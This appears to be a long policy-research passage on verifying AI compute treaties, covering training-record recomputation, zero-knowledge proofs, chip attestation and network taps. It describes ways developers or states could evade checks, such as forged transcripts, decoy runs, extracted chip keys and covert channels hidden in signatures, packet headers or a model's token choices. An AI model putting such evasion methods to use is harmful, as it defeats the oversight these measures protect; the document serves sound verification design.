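The scheme is useful for testing completeness because it includes entries for empty points. Suppose American intelligence suspects a secret plant. The United States sends the coordinates, and North Korea has to open that file. If the plant is listed, inspectors can visit it later in the process. If North Korea recorded the location as empty, it has made a specific denial that it can't take back, and a special inspection can test it.

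The chance of finding a false declaration depends on who chooses which files to open. If 15 of 150 declared sites had false entries and the United States inspected 20 at random, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If North Korea chose the order, it could leave those 15 until last. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea may prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. The scheme also requires the kind of special inspection that North Korea refused in 1993, and the United States would reveal something about its intelligence each time it asked about a location.

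Other proposals apply similar methods to existing arsenals. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state without a treaty partner could commit to a limit on its missiles and use public random numbers to select which empty silos it must show to satellites. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a digital "passport" for tracking each warhead. Neither proposal would make a false entry true. Reilly (2026) acknowledges the same limit in *Verifiable Safeguards Records*, a draft technical standard for nuclear records.

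A treaty on computing could use the same map. A grid over China with lines one minute apart would have about eight million points, and opening one file would take 24 intermediate hashes. The outer layer might give the number of chips at a site, and the inner layer the commitments to its training logs. An American analyst who noticed a large new substation could ask about that point without learning where China's other data centres were. The United States would have to answer similar questions about its own territory.

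### Checking the declared run

In *Reconstructing nuclear histories with archives*, Göttsche (2024) explains that analysts first check whether documents from an inspected state are consistent with one another and then make physical measurements.

The first step would probably catch fewer forgeries in AI training records than in a reactor's archive. The developer in the earlier example that changed its utilisation from 60 per cent to 40 would also have to reduce its token count from 20 trillion to 13.3 trillion and adjust the logs of every training step. A program can make these changes in an afternoon, whereas a forger of South Africa's records would have had to fake fifteen years of paperwork.

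The second step depends on what inspectors can measure. The main figures in the declared run are unequally easy to check.

| Figure in the record | Outside evidence | What would remain in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 chips | Sales and customs records, a count on site | Whether the developer used chips elsewhere |
| 2,000,000 seconds | Electricity meter | Whether the chips were training this model throughout |
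| 40 per cent utilisation | Electricity meter, roughly | Small differences that matter near the threshold |
| 100 billion parameters | The finished model's files | Very little |
| 13.3 trillion tokens | Data files, the model's performance | How much data the developer left out of the record |

Chip deliveries set an upper limit on the computation a run could have used. At peak speed for the declared time, 10,000 chips would have performed 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. A correct chip count therefore can't show that the run was legal, though it would expose a developer that had declared 10,000 chips and used 12,500.

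Electricity is better for checking the length of a run. Suppose the site draws 12 megawatts during training. It would use about 6,600 megawatt-hours over 23 days, and about 8,400 over 29 days, the length needed to reach the threshold. An inspector could see the difference on the electricity bill. The developer might answer that its chips spent the last six days running finished models for customers, and the inspector would then need the kind of evidence from power rhythms described earlier.

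Utilisation is the hardest figure to check, because a chip that is waiting for data still draws a lot of power. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 0.8 kilowatts plus another 0.1 for every 10 percentage points of utilisation. The site would then draw 12 megawatts at 40 per cent utilisation and 14 at 60 per cent. If the record gave 40 per cent when the true figure was 60, it would understate the computation by a third but the power by only a seventh.

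If the verifying state's estimate of the power needed could be wrong by 10 per cent either way, a reading of 12 megawatts would fit any utilisation between 28 and 52 per cent. The run could have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could have been below or above the threshold. If the error were 5 per cent, the top of the range would fall to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the verifying state could be fairly confident that the run was legal.

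Nobody has yet shown that such precision is possible against a developer that is trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues say that predicting a training run's best achievable utilisation and power use is one of the unsolved research problems. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

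The remaining evidence is the model, whose files show the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. In principle, a model's performance could roughly indicate the number of tokens, since models trained on more data predict text better. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for this relationship in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Extrapolated to a model with 100 billion parameters, it gives a prediction error of about 1.85 after 13.3 trillion tokens and 1.84 after 20 trillion. The hidden third of the training would therefore reduce the error by about half a per cent, which a developer could plausibly attribute to cleaner data.

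North Korea couldn't change the rate at which plutonium-241 decays, and the same rate applied in every laboratory that tested the samples. For AI training, nobody knows of a similarly fixed relation between the operations in a run and anything left behind in the chips or the model. After the run, the chips are used for other work, which overwrites their memory. The closest equivalent to americium dating may be checking which events the model can describe. If the record dates the end of training to March and the model can describe events from June, somebody trained it later. But the developer could say that it added the news in a small update, and the test doesn't measure how much computation the later training used.

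Checkpoints offer more, because an inspector can rerun the training between two of them and compare the result.

### A material balance for computing

The declared run might be honest and the record still incomplete. The computing equivalent of the uranium balance would compare what a data centre could have done with everything its owner says it did:

available chip-hours = declared training + declared inference + research + repairs and idle time

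At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10^26 operations in a year. The declared run accounts for a little over 6 per cent of this. A secret run at the threshold would use only 8 per cent, so ruling one out would require accounting for the year's capacity with an error well below that. In a data centre with 100,000 such chips, the same secret run would use 0.8 per cent of the year's capacity, so the error would have to be smaller still.

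South African managers kept poor accounts of depleted uranium because it seemed to have no value. Developers may keep equally poor accounts of failed experiments, idle chips and short tests for the same reason. An honest developer could then have a gap in its records big enough to look like a hidden training run. A treaty could reduce this problem by specifying which uses of chips developers must log, how often they must record electricity use and how long they must keep the figures. The rule would need to take effect before the runs it covers, because nobody can measure a run's electricity use after it ends.

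The balance also has to cover every large site. If the developer secretly continued the training at a second data centre, as in the earlier example of an incomplete record, the chips, electricity bills and logs at the first site would still match. The extra 4 × 10^24 FLOP would appear as an unexplained 3 per cent of the year's capacity at a second site of the same size, but only if the verifying state knew about that site. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence to reveal the broad outlines of a rival's investment in chips and power, but not which computations it runs. The verifying state might therefore find the second site on its own, but it would still need the host state's records and meters to learn which computations had run there.

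## The view that training records can be checked by recomputation and proof

A training record can be checked by *recomputation*, which means repeating part of the training it describes. If a developer has kept its data, code, settings and checkpoints, somebody else can load one checkpoint, train the model on the same data in the same order, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. This is an advantage over a reactor log, since nobody could run the Yongbyon reactor again from 1986 to see whether North Korea's 18,822 pages of records were right.

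Advocates hope that recomputation and proof would let a verifying state use a rival's record without trusting the people who wrote it. This hope is fairly reasonable for a run that the developer has declared, though the methods are new and the best-documented tests used small models. It is much less reasonable for checking whether the developer declared every run.

### The training transcript

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) called the files that make this possible a *training transcript*. The transcript contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The settings include the random seed, a number from which the program generates all its random numbers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) then developed tests for such transcripts. It defined *proof-of-training-data*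 as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model.

Take the declared run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP again, and suppose that it took a million steps of two seconds each, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. That divides it into 1,000 segments of about 33 minutes. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. Before training starts, the developer gives the verifying state a commitment to its data, code and settings.
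2. The program generates the model's random starting parameters and shuffles the data in a way that follows from the committed files.
3. Whenever the program saves a checkpoint, the developer hands over its hash.
4. After the run, the verifying state picks some segments at random, and the developer opens the files for them.
5. The verifying state compares the files with the early hashes, reruns each segment from its first checkpoint, and measures how close the result comes to the second.

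Rerunning everything would take too much computing power. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this routinely would need as much for its audits as all the developers combined. Rerunning only 30 of the 1,000 segments would take 3 per cent of the original computation, which 300 chips like the developer's could do in 23 days.

The developer also has to store a lot of data. Each checkpoint must include the parameters and the running averages used to adjust them, so that training can be restarted properly. At a total of 12 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of the 100-billion-parameter model would take up 1.2 terabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints would take up 1.2 petabytes. A company with the money for 10,000 such chips could afford this storage.

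### Why the early schemes failed

Checkpoints alone prove little, because a dishonest developer can invent a training history that fits the finished model. In Shavit's extreme example, a developer claims that the finished model was the random starting point and that no training took place.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief might have the finished model but wouldn't have the files from its training, so the real owner could prove its claim by producing them. Later researchers forged training transcripts that passed the checks. Some forgeries relied on a conveniently chosen starting point, and others on made-up or reordered data.

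Verifying a treaty requires a stricter test than settling an ownership dispute. A thief has no reason to spend more on forging a training record than it would cost to train a model from scratch, but a developer hiding a violation might be willing to spend twice what the run cost. The developer also has the true transcript to work from.

Choi and colleagues responded by taking away the developer's freedom to choose the starting point and the order of the data. If H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items of training data and r is a random number chosen by the developer, the seed is

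s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

A public formula then turns the seed into the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. The developer can vary r to run several experiments, but it can't choose the result. Changing one item of data changes the seed, and therefore the starting parameters and the data order.

In the earlier example, a developer cut its declared training data from 20 trillion tokens to 13.3 trillion. Under this scheme, the shorter dataset would have produced a completely different order, and the real checkpoints wouldn't match it. The developer could try other datasets in the hope of finding one that fitted, but there are far too many possible orders for guessing to work.

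The scheme does not mathematically guarantee that all forgeries will fail. Shavit thinks the verifier still has an advantage, because it could keep some of its tests secret until the developer had committed to a transcript. The IAEA similarly keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret.

### The experiments of 2023

Choi and colleagues tried their tests on GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They trained a 124-million-parameter version on 8.8 billion tokens, using four chips and saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in the declared run. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters.

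Their test that needed the least computation relied on the model's short-term memory of its training data. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a developer claims that it trained on certain data just before saving a checkpoint, that checkpoint should therefore show an unusually large advantage on that data. The test only requires running the model, which takes less computation than training it, and a sample of 1 per cent of the data was enough. This test and a check of the data's order would together add about 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run.

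The researchers then forged training records themselves. When they joined checkpoints from two separate runs, the parameters jumped abruptly at the join, and the later model had not memorised the data from before the join. When they filled a gap with invented checkpoints, the usual pattern of memorisation was missing. They also skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the declared data in some runs, and the memory test consistently distinguished these runs from honest training.

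Extra data was harder to detect, which matters because a developer hiding a large run would want to leave data out of the record. The researchers secretly added text to one of the 18 segments, either an extra 50 per cent of the same kind or an extra 5 per cent of computer code. The memory test did not detect the addition, since a verifier can't test a model's memory of data the verifier doesn't know about. But the parameters changed unusually far in the altered segment, and rerunning it gave a clearly different result. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to only a few segments would escape both tests.

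The scheme also requires the developer to know the training data in advance. In *reinforcement learning*, where a model tries tasks and learns from the results, the model generates much of its data during training, so the developer can't commit to that data beforehand. This gap has become more serious since 2023 because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their best models.

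### Why an honest rerun gives a slightly different answer

Chips round numbers after each calculation, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 up to 101.

Real chips keep more digits, but a training run contains an enormous number of such sums, and thousands of chips may combine their results in whatever order they arrive. Two honest runs from the same checkpoint therefore drift apart. A verifier has to allow for this by setting a tolerance, usually for an error like this one:

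error = distance between the two results / average distance that each moved from the start

"Distance" here means straight-line distance, calculated over billions of parameters instead of two or three dimensions. If training moves the parameters by about 10 units in a segment and the rerun ends 0.3 units from the developer's checkpoint, the error is 3 per cent. A verifier using a tolerance of 2 per cent would wrongly accuse this developer, while one using 5 per cent would clear it but would also clear a developer that had deliberately moved the result by 3 per cent.

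How much this matters depends on what the treaty limits. Training on 50% more data changes the parameters a good deal, so a loose tolerance may be enough to police a compute threshold. It is riskier if the treaty bans certain training data or hidden behaviour, because small changes to the parameters can create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. Choi and colleagues' tests can't detect changes that small.

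The problem is worse between rivals that use different chips, because the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce the training. If a Chinese developer trained a model on Huawei chips and a US inspector reran the training on Nvidia chips, the inspector would probably have to accept a larger error. The inspector could borrow or buy Huawei chips instead, but would have reason to distrust hardware from a rival.

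Developers can remove most of the variation by forcing their chips to do every sum in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that this adds between 1.6 and 8.2 per cent to training time for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. At the upper end, the 23-day run would take almost two days longer. A verifier with the same hardware and software could then require an exact match, and would only have to compare two hashes to check it.

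Very large models are harder to check because developers often split single layers of the model between chips. With this arrangement, the available fixed-order settings reduce communication speed between the chips by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing special software to avoid this slowdown. Shavit thinks developers would accept checks that added 1 per cent to their costs much more readily than checks that added 20 per cent.

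### What 3,200 checks can find

Suppose that a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 checks on records of which 0.1 per cent are false. Each check has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing a false record, so the chance that all 3,200 miss is about 4 per cent, and the verifier has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. This holds whether there are a million records or a trillion. The records are hashes of the traffic into and out of a data centre, which a device on its cables would collect.

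The formula gives lower odds of detection when the verifier has to rerun whole segments of training. If a tenth of the 1,000 segments in the declared run were false, 30 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding one. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. The verifier couldn't run 3,200 different checks, because there are only 1,000 segments.

Checking single steps would help, since a sample of 3,200 steps is only 0.32 per cent of a million-step run, but the verifier needs the state of the model just before each one. Saving the parameters alone after every step would take 200 petabytes. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could instead rerun a chosen segment on its own chips and save more checkpoints along the way. The verifier would pick one of the shorter segments between those checkpoints, and the two parties could repeat this until the segment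 was small enough to check with little computation.

Random checks work best when a developer's lie affects many segments of the training record. If a record had 1,000 segments and the developer left a third of the data out of each, every segment would be false and one rerun would expose the lie. If the developer instead left out the final third of training and attached the finished model to the last declared checkpoint, only one segment would be false, and 30 random reruns would have a 3 per cent chance of including it. But the parameters would have to change much more in that segment than in any other, so the verifier would know which one to rerun first.

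In all these cases, p is a fraction of the records the developer handed over. A separate run that left no trace in those records doesn't raise p, and no number of checks of them would find it.

### Proofs that hide the data

To rerun a segment, somebody has to load the developer's data, code and parameters into a computer that both sides trust. Otherwise, the developer would be giving its secrets to a rival. A *zero-knowledge proof* could avoid this problem by convincing a verifier that a statement about a hidden file is true without revealing anything else about the file.

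For one training step, a developer might prove this statement: "I have parameters and a batch of data that match these commitments, and training on the batch produces parameters that match this next commitment." The verifier would learn that the step followed the rules without seeing the data or the parameters. If the proof also counted the steps and their size, the verifier could learn the total FLOP of the declared run.

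The most common kinds of proof turn a long calculation into equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is a million can be equal at no more than a million values of x. The verifier chooses x at random from about 2^255 possibilities, so the chance that a false equation holds there is less than one in 10^70. Checking the equation at one point is much quicker than repeating the calculation. The developer mixes in random numbers so that its answers don't reveal the hidden values.

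Producing such proofs is slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list systems that prove a single run of a finished model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The largest model they list for proofs of training is the same size, but those proofs cover only *fine-tuning* of a small add-on to the model and take about 250 seconds per step. A million steps would take almost eight years at that speed. Earlier work on full training covered models with only tens of millions of parameters.

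Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself, and would also reveal the model's design. Proving only a sample of steps would still be impractical. In a run of a million steps, proving one step would take half as much computation as the whole run, and proving 30 would take 15 times as much as the run.

Existing proofs also describe a slightly different calculation from the one the AI chips performed. The proofs use whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, somewhat as hours wrap round at 12, while the chips use fractions and constantly round them. This difference may be acceptable for showing that a model gave a certain answer, but it makes the proofs poorly suited to a treaty that requires proof of what the chips did.

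Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think these problems come from current designs, not from zero-knowledge proofs in general. They would have the developer commit to intermediate results during training. If the verifier later asked about a step, the developer would rerun it on ordinary chips and prove only that randomly chosen parts of the calculation matched the commitments. The proof would use the same rounding as the chips. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run and that a working prototype would take about three years.

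Those figures are estimates for a system that doesn't exist, so they are not yet a sound basis for planning a treaty. The proposal lists 13 unsolved problems. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a design many leading developers have adopted. It also needs a device on the network or some other outside witness, because a developer working alone could make consistent commitments to computations that never happened.

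### How long signatures and hashes last

A dispute about a training run might arise ten or twenty years later, and the digital signatures on its record may not be reliable for that long. The most widely used signatures depend on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve, such as factoring very large numbers. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, and a mathematical discovery might make them easier for ordinary computers. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published standards for new types of signature that should resist quantum computers.

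If somebody breaks an old signature scheme, anyone with the developer's public key can work out the developer's private key and sign a false log backdated by years. The opposite problem may be more awkward for a treaty, because a host state that regrets a true declaration could claim that its rival forged the signature, and the signature alone could no longer show whether that claim was true.

Hash commitments should last longer. The best known quantum method would need about 2^128 attempts to find a file that matched a given SHA-256 hash. But older hash functions have failed in a more limited way. In 2017, when many programs still used SHA-1, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

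They had constructed both files together, which is easier than finding a file that matches an existing hash. A dishonest developer could do the same with two training logs, hand over their shared hash, and decide later which log to reveal. This mostly threatens commitments made after such a method becomes known. A hash that a verifying state received ten years before then would still rule out substitution, unless somebody also learned how to match existing hashes.

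Before an old hash function becomes unsafe, the two states can renew the evidence by hashing all the files and their signatures with a newer function and exchanging the results. If each state archives a hash of the other's signed declarations in the year they are signed, a declaration with a signature forged in 2040 and backdated to 2026 won't match any hash archived in 2026. Publishing the hashes would also let outsiders confirm the date. The US company Surety began printing hashes in the *New York Times* for this purpose in 1995.

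### A decoy run

A government that colludes with its developer can pay for a second, real training run and declare that one, which is simpler than forging a transcript.

In the running example, a decoy of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would occupy 10,000 chips for 23 days, or about 5.6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $11 million, a small sum for a state that expects a secret model to give it an advantage over its rival. Every commitment would match, every rerun would succeed and any zero-knowledge proof would be valid, because the declared record would be true.

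Recomputation can therefore support the claim that a run happened as recorded, but not the claim that it was the only run. Shavit makes the same point about companies that voluntarily publish hashed transcripts, since publication wouldn't prove that they hadn't trained other models. Suppose that the verifying state's initial suspicion is 10 per cent, and that 90 of every 100 violators pay for a decoy while recomputation catches the other ten. A record that passed would lower that suspicion to 90 in 990, or about 9.1 per cent. If the host government had no part in most violations, passing would lower suspicion much more, because a rogue developer would find a decoy harder to pay for and to hide from its own staff.

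Recomputation also doesn't show how fast the original chips worked. A developer could declare 23 days at 40 per cent utilisation but finish the same training in 15 days at 60 per cent. That would leave almost eight days for another 4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to push the model over the threshold if the developer continued training from the last checkpoint. An accurate electricity meter might reveal the extra computation.

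A decoy takes up chips that the developer could otherwise use for a secret run. But this helps the verifying state only if it can account for the other 94 per cent of the year's chip-hours, including any that the developer described as inference.

### Whether to start with inference

Some advocates would check inference first and leave training, which is harder, until later. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its creators present as a recommendation and not a prediction, imagines the US and Chinese governments jointly delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under its Plan A, monitored data centres would run approved models with approved code, and a verifying state would rerun a sample of their outputs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the verification technology would take one or two years to prepare.

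*If you can't trust then verify* describes how this could work day to day. The data centre's operator keeps the input that produced each output, usually a single user's prompt, and the verifier has a hash of each output. Thousands of times a day, the verifier names an output to audit, and a secure computer inside the data centre repeats the calculation.

Such checks take little computation. Inference takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens from the 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. A single step of the declared training run needs 8 × 10^18, or 40,000 times as much. The verifier could rerun 3,200 answers with less than a tenth of that step's computation. The approved model is also a fixed file whose hash both sides can know in advance, while a model in training changes every two seconds.

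*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* likewise starts with recomputation, and would replace it with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. A commenter on the post recommends starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. Those audits could test what a model can do, but they would be weak evidence of how long it was trained.

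Checking outputs may restrain training less than this plan assumes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, although a later note expects some of the stronger measures the essay calls for to be workable within months.

The case for starting with inference is strongest if a treaty pauses all training of new models, because the verifying state can then treat any computation that doesn't match an approved model as suspicious. The case is weaker if the treaty permits training runs below 10^25 FLOP, because its members would still need training transcripts to tell legal runs from illegal ones.

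Either kind of treaty would need an independent list of what the data centres received and sent. If the operator's own software compiled the list, it could omit a secret project's traffic, and the verifier would not know to ask for those outputs.

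## The view that records must come from devices both sides can check

Anyone compiling an independent list of a rival's data-centre traffic must do so on the rival's territory. Arms-control engineers faced the same problem in the late 1970s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Each side wanted seismometers on the other's soil to detect underground explosions, but an American instrument in Soviet Kazakhstan would have sent its readings home through a country that might want to alter them.

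### Seismometers and missile silos

Gustavus Simmons, an American mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem for years. Encrypting the readings would have made them hard to alter unnoticed, but Soviet officials would have had to let a foreign device on their territory send messages they couldn't read.

Simmons looked for a way to authenticate the readings without hiding them. The instrument would send its measurements unencrypted, followed by a digital signature made with a private key sealed inside it. It would erase the key if anyone opened the casing. Soviet officials could read every number and check every signature with the public key, but they couldn't sign a false reading.

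The signature could still hide a message. Simmons discovered this in 1978 while studying a plan to let the Soviet Union count the American missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Soviet sensors would have sent signed messages from the silos. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, and Simmons showed that a signature could secretly carry them.

Many signature schemes use a new random number for each signature, so one message has a vast number of valid signatures. A dishonest sensor can try random numbers until the last ten bits of the signature match its silo's number, which takes about 1,000 attempts. The Americans would see a valid signature on a harmless message, while Soviet analysts would read the silo's number from the signature.

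*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) describes two prisoners who may exchange letters only if the warden can read them. Engineers now use the term *active warden* for a device that rewrites messages in transit to remove anything hidden in them.

A treaty device therefore has to meet three conditions. The host must be able to read everything the device sends out, the monitoring state must be able to confirm that nobody has altered the data, and neither side must be able to hide a message in the data.

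### How remote attestation works

Some AI chips can already sign the reports about their software that remote attestation requires. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes how this works on Nvidia's H100, and the general procedure is a chain with four links:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
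2. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware (its built-in control software) that carries the manufacturer's signature.
3. The chip hashes the software it loads.
4. A verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the hashes, so that its owner can't pass off an old report as a current one.

The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hashes with those of the expected software. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that such a report can show a third party that a chip is a real Nvidia product with the latest security updates. With *confidential computing*, which runs a program in a sealed-off part of the chip, the report can also show which code is running there.

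Suppose the 10,000 chips in the earlier example ran an approved program that counts operations, and each signed a total of 8 × 10^20. A domestic regulator could add these up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP without reading any of the developer's logs. It would have good reason to believe the sum, because the chips' manufacturer gains little by understating a customer's total and a court could order the manufacturer to explain how it guards its keys. Ansari considers this kind of attestation one of the mechanisms best suited to domestic regulation.

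The technology isn't ready for a run of that size. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for large-scale training. The H100 has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that somebody wants to cheat.

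### Who made the chip and who has it

The *root of trust* is the part or party that must be trustworthy for any later check to be reliable. For remote attestation this is the manufacturer, and every large manufacturer of AI chips is subject to some government's laws.

If each country's data centres used chips made by its own companies, China would have to trust Nvidia when checking an American data centre, and the United States would have to trust Huawei when checking a Chinese one. Either government could secretly order its manufacturer to certify a key that exists only in a software imitation of a chip. The imitation could then produce valid signatures for any total the government wanted.

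If a company from the verifying state made the chips, the host has reason to worry about what else they do. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A host in China's position could also suspect that the United States might use Nvidia's keys to forge a report showing a violation.

The operator of a data centre has physical possession of its chips, whoever made them. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix reported in *TEE.fail* (2025) that they had extracted signing keys from current Intel and AMD server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With those keys they could forge reports that passed as genuine. They also defeated the protection of Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on such processors. Intel and AMD don't claim that these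 products withstand an attacker with physical access. That is reasonable for a cloud customer, but it leaves a serious gap when the data centre's operator is the one suspected of cheating.

Inspecting chips for tampering before installation would help only partly. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available methods and, as summarised by Cankaya and colleagues, concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A state might add a malicious component to the design, change the impurities in a few transistors, or swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging, and a software update could not repair the chip.

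Ansari argues that security doesn't have to be perfect. Even a powerful state can't economically open and probe thousands of chips one at a time, so it would be enough if tampering left traces that inspectors could find later, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This argument is plausible for attacks that need a specialised laboratory, but less reassuring for an attack that uses $1,000 of reusable equipment. It also doesn't help if the manufacturer builds a flaw into every chip, which Ansari regards as the more serious threat from states.

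### A guard processor beside every chip

One proposal, *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (FlexHEG), would redesign the hardware with a treaty in mind. It would put a second, secure processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor would monitor everything going into and out of the chip. It could count operations and stop the chip once a training run passed an agreed limit.

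*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that the processor would apply the rules locally, without sending details of the chip's activity to anyone. An agreed group of governments would have to approve any change to the rules. If anyone broke into the case, the chip would disable itself. Ammann, who helped write the FlexHEG proposal, wants the whole design published so that every party can examine it.

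With FlexHEG, the hardware rather than the developer would produce the training record, and it could prevent violations that other methods could only detect. But a published design doesn't show that the factory followed it, so a rival would still have to worry about hidden changes to the silicon. FlexHEG also wouldn't cover chips already in use. Its designers, as Ansari quotes them, expect that "early versions may need to compromise on security", and they doubt that states would accept fully automatic enforcement, because it would look like a violation of sovereignty. A reader commenting on Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse's article asked whether Xi would accept the solution.

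### Watching the cables

Cankaya and colleagues would avoid the problem of trusted chips by putting a *network tap*, a device that copies or fingerprints traffic, on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A hidden model is of limited use to a government that can't get the model or its answers out of the building.

The tap hashes all the traffic that passes through it and sends only the hashes to the verifying state. The host keeps the traffic. Later, the verifying state can pick a hash and ask to have the data behind it checked. One hash might cover 150 packets, with 120 from one complete answer and 30 from the start of the next.

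The tap would sit in what Cankaya and colleagues call a Secure Gateway Device, which has to meet Simmons's three conditions at the speed of a modern network. An internet packet has a header, like the address on an envelope, and several of the header's fields can take almost any value. If a customer's computer can send a request from port 5000 or port 5001, the choice of port carries one bit. At 1,000 requests a second, this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day that no one reading the messages would notice.

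An active warden in the gateway therefore overwrites these fields. It can't fill them with zeros or follow a fixed rule, because some of them must be unpredictable to protect connections from hijackers. It needs random numbers, but whichever side supplied them could use them to send out a hidden message, as the sensor in the silo could.

Cankaya and colleagues solve this with shared coin flips. Each side's generator produces a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If the American generator produces 1011 and the Chinese one 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random, and the commitments stop either side from choosing after it has seen the other's number. The two sides make these numbers in bulk beforehand,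 and the warden has to use them in order.

A sender could also encode a message in the timing of packets, by pausing slightly longer for a 1 than for a 0. To prevent this, the gateway holds all packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

The two sides monitor each other's equipment through optical splitters, small pieces of glass that divide the light in a fibre into two identical copies and have no software to corrupt.

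| Part of the gateway | Who controls it | How the other side checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random number generators | One for each side | Each commits to its number before seeing the other's |
| Active warden | Neither has to trust it | Both see its output and compare it with the shared numbers |
| Hash processor | Verifying state | The host receives a copy of every hash and recomputes it |
| Timing device for the hashes | Host | The verifying state compares what comes out with what it sent in |

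The gateway doesn't require both sides to trust any one processor. If the verifying state tried to use its hash processor to send home a piece of the host's data disguised as a hash, the host would see that the string didn't match its own calculation. Both sides ultimately rely on the way light behaves in glass, which is the same in China and the United States.

Very short messages could still be guessed from their hashes, as short files can. A packet holding a single token in a standard wrapper would have only about 200,000 possible contents, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

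### What the gateway would cost

For a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of such a data centre. The verifying state would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Both storage estimates are deliberately pessimistic, because they assume that every token travels in its own 200-byte packet.

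The gateway would use ordinary parts. Stock exchanges already use similar taps to timestamp every trade precisely, and the programmable chip that would do the hashing costs about $4,000. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the gateway is still only a design. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre commonly carries 100,000 megabits a second. They argue, with examples from other networks, that purpose-built equipment can close this gap.

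### What could still get out

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A language model usually picks each token partly at random from several likely ones, so a dishonest operator could steer the choices to encode a hidden message. Rerunning the answer catches most of this steering, but small rounding differences between runs could still let the operator hide about 0.1 bits per token.

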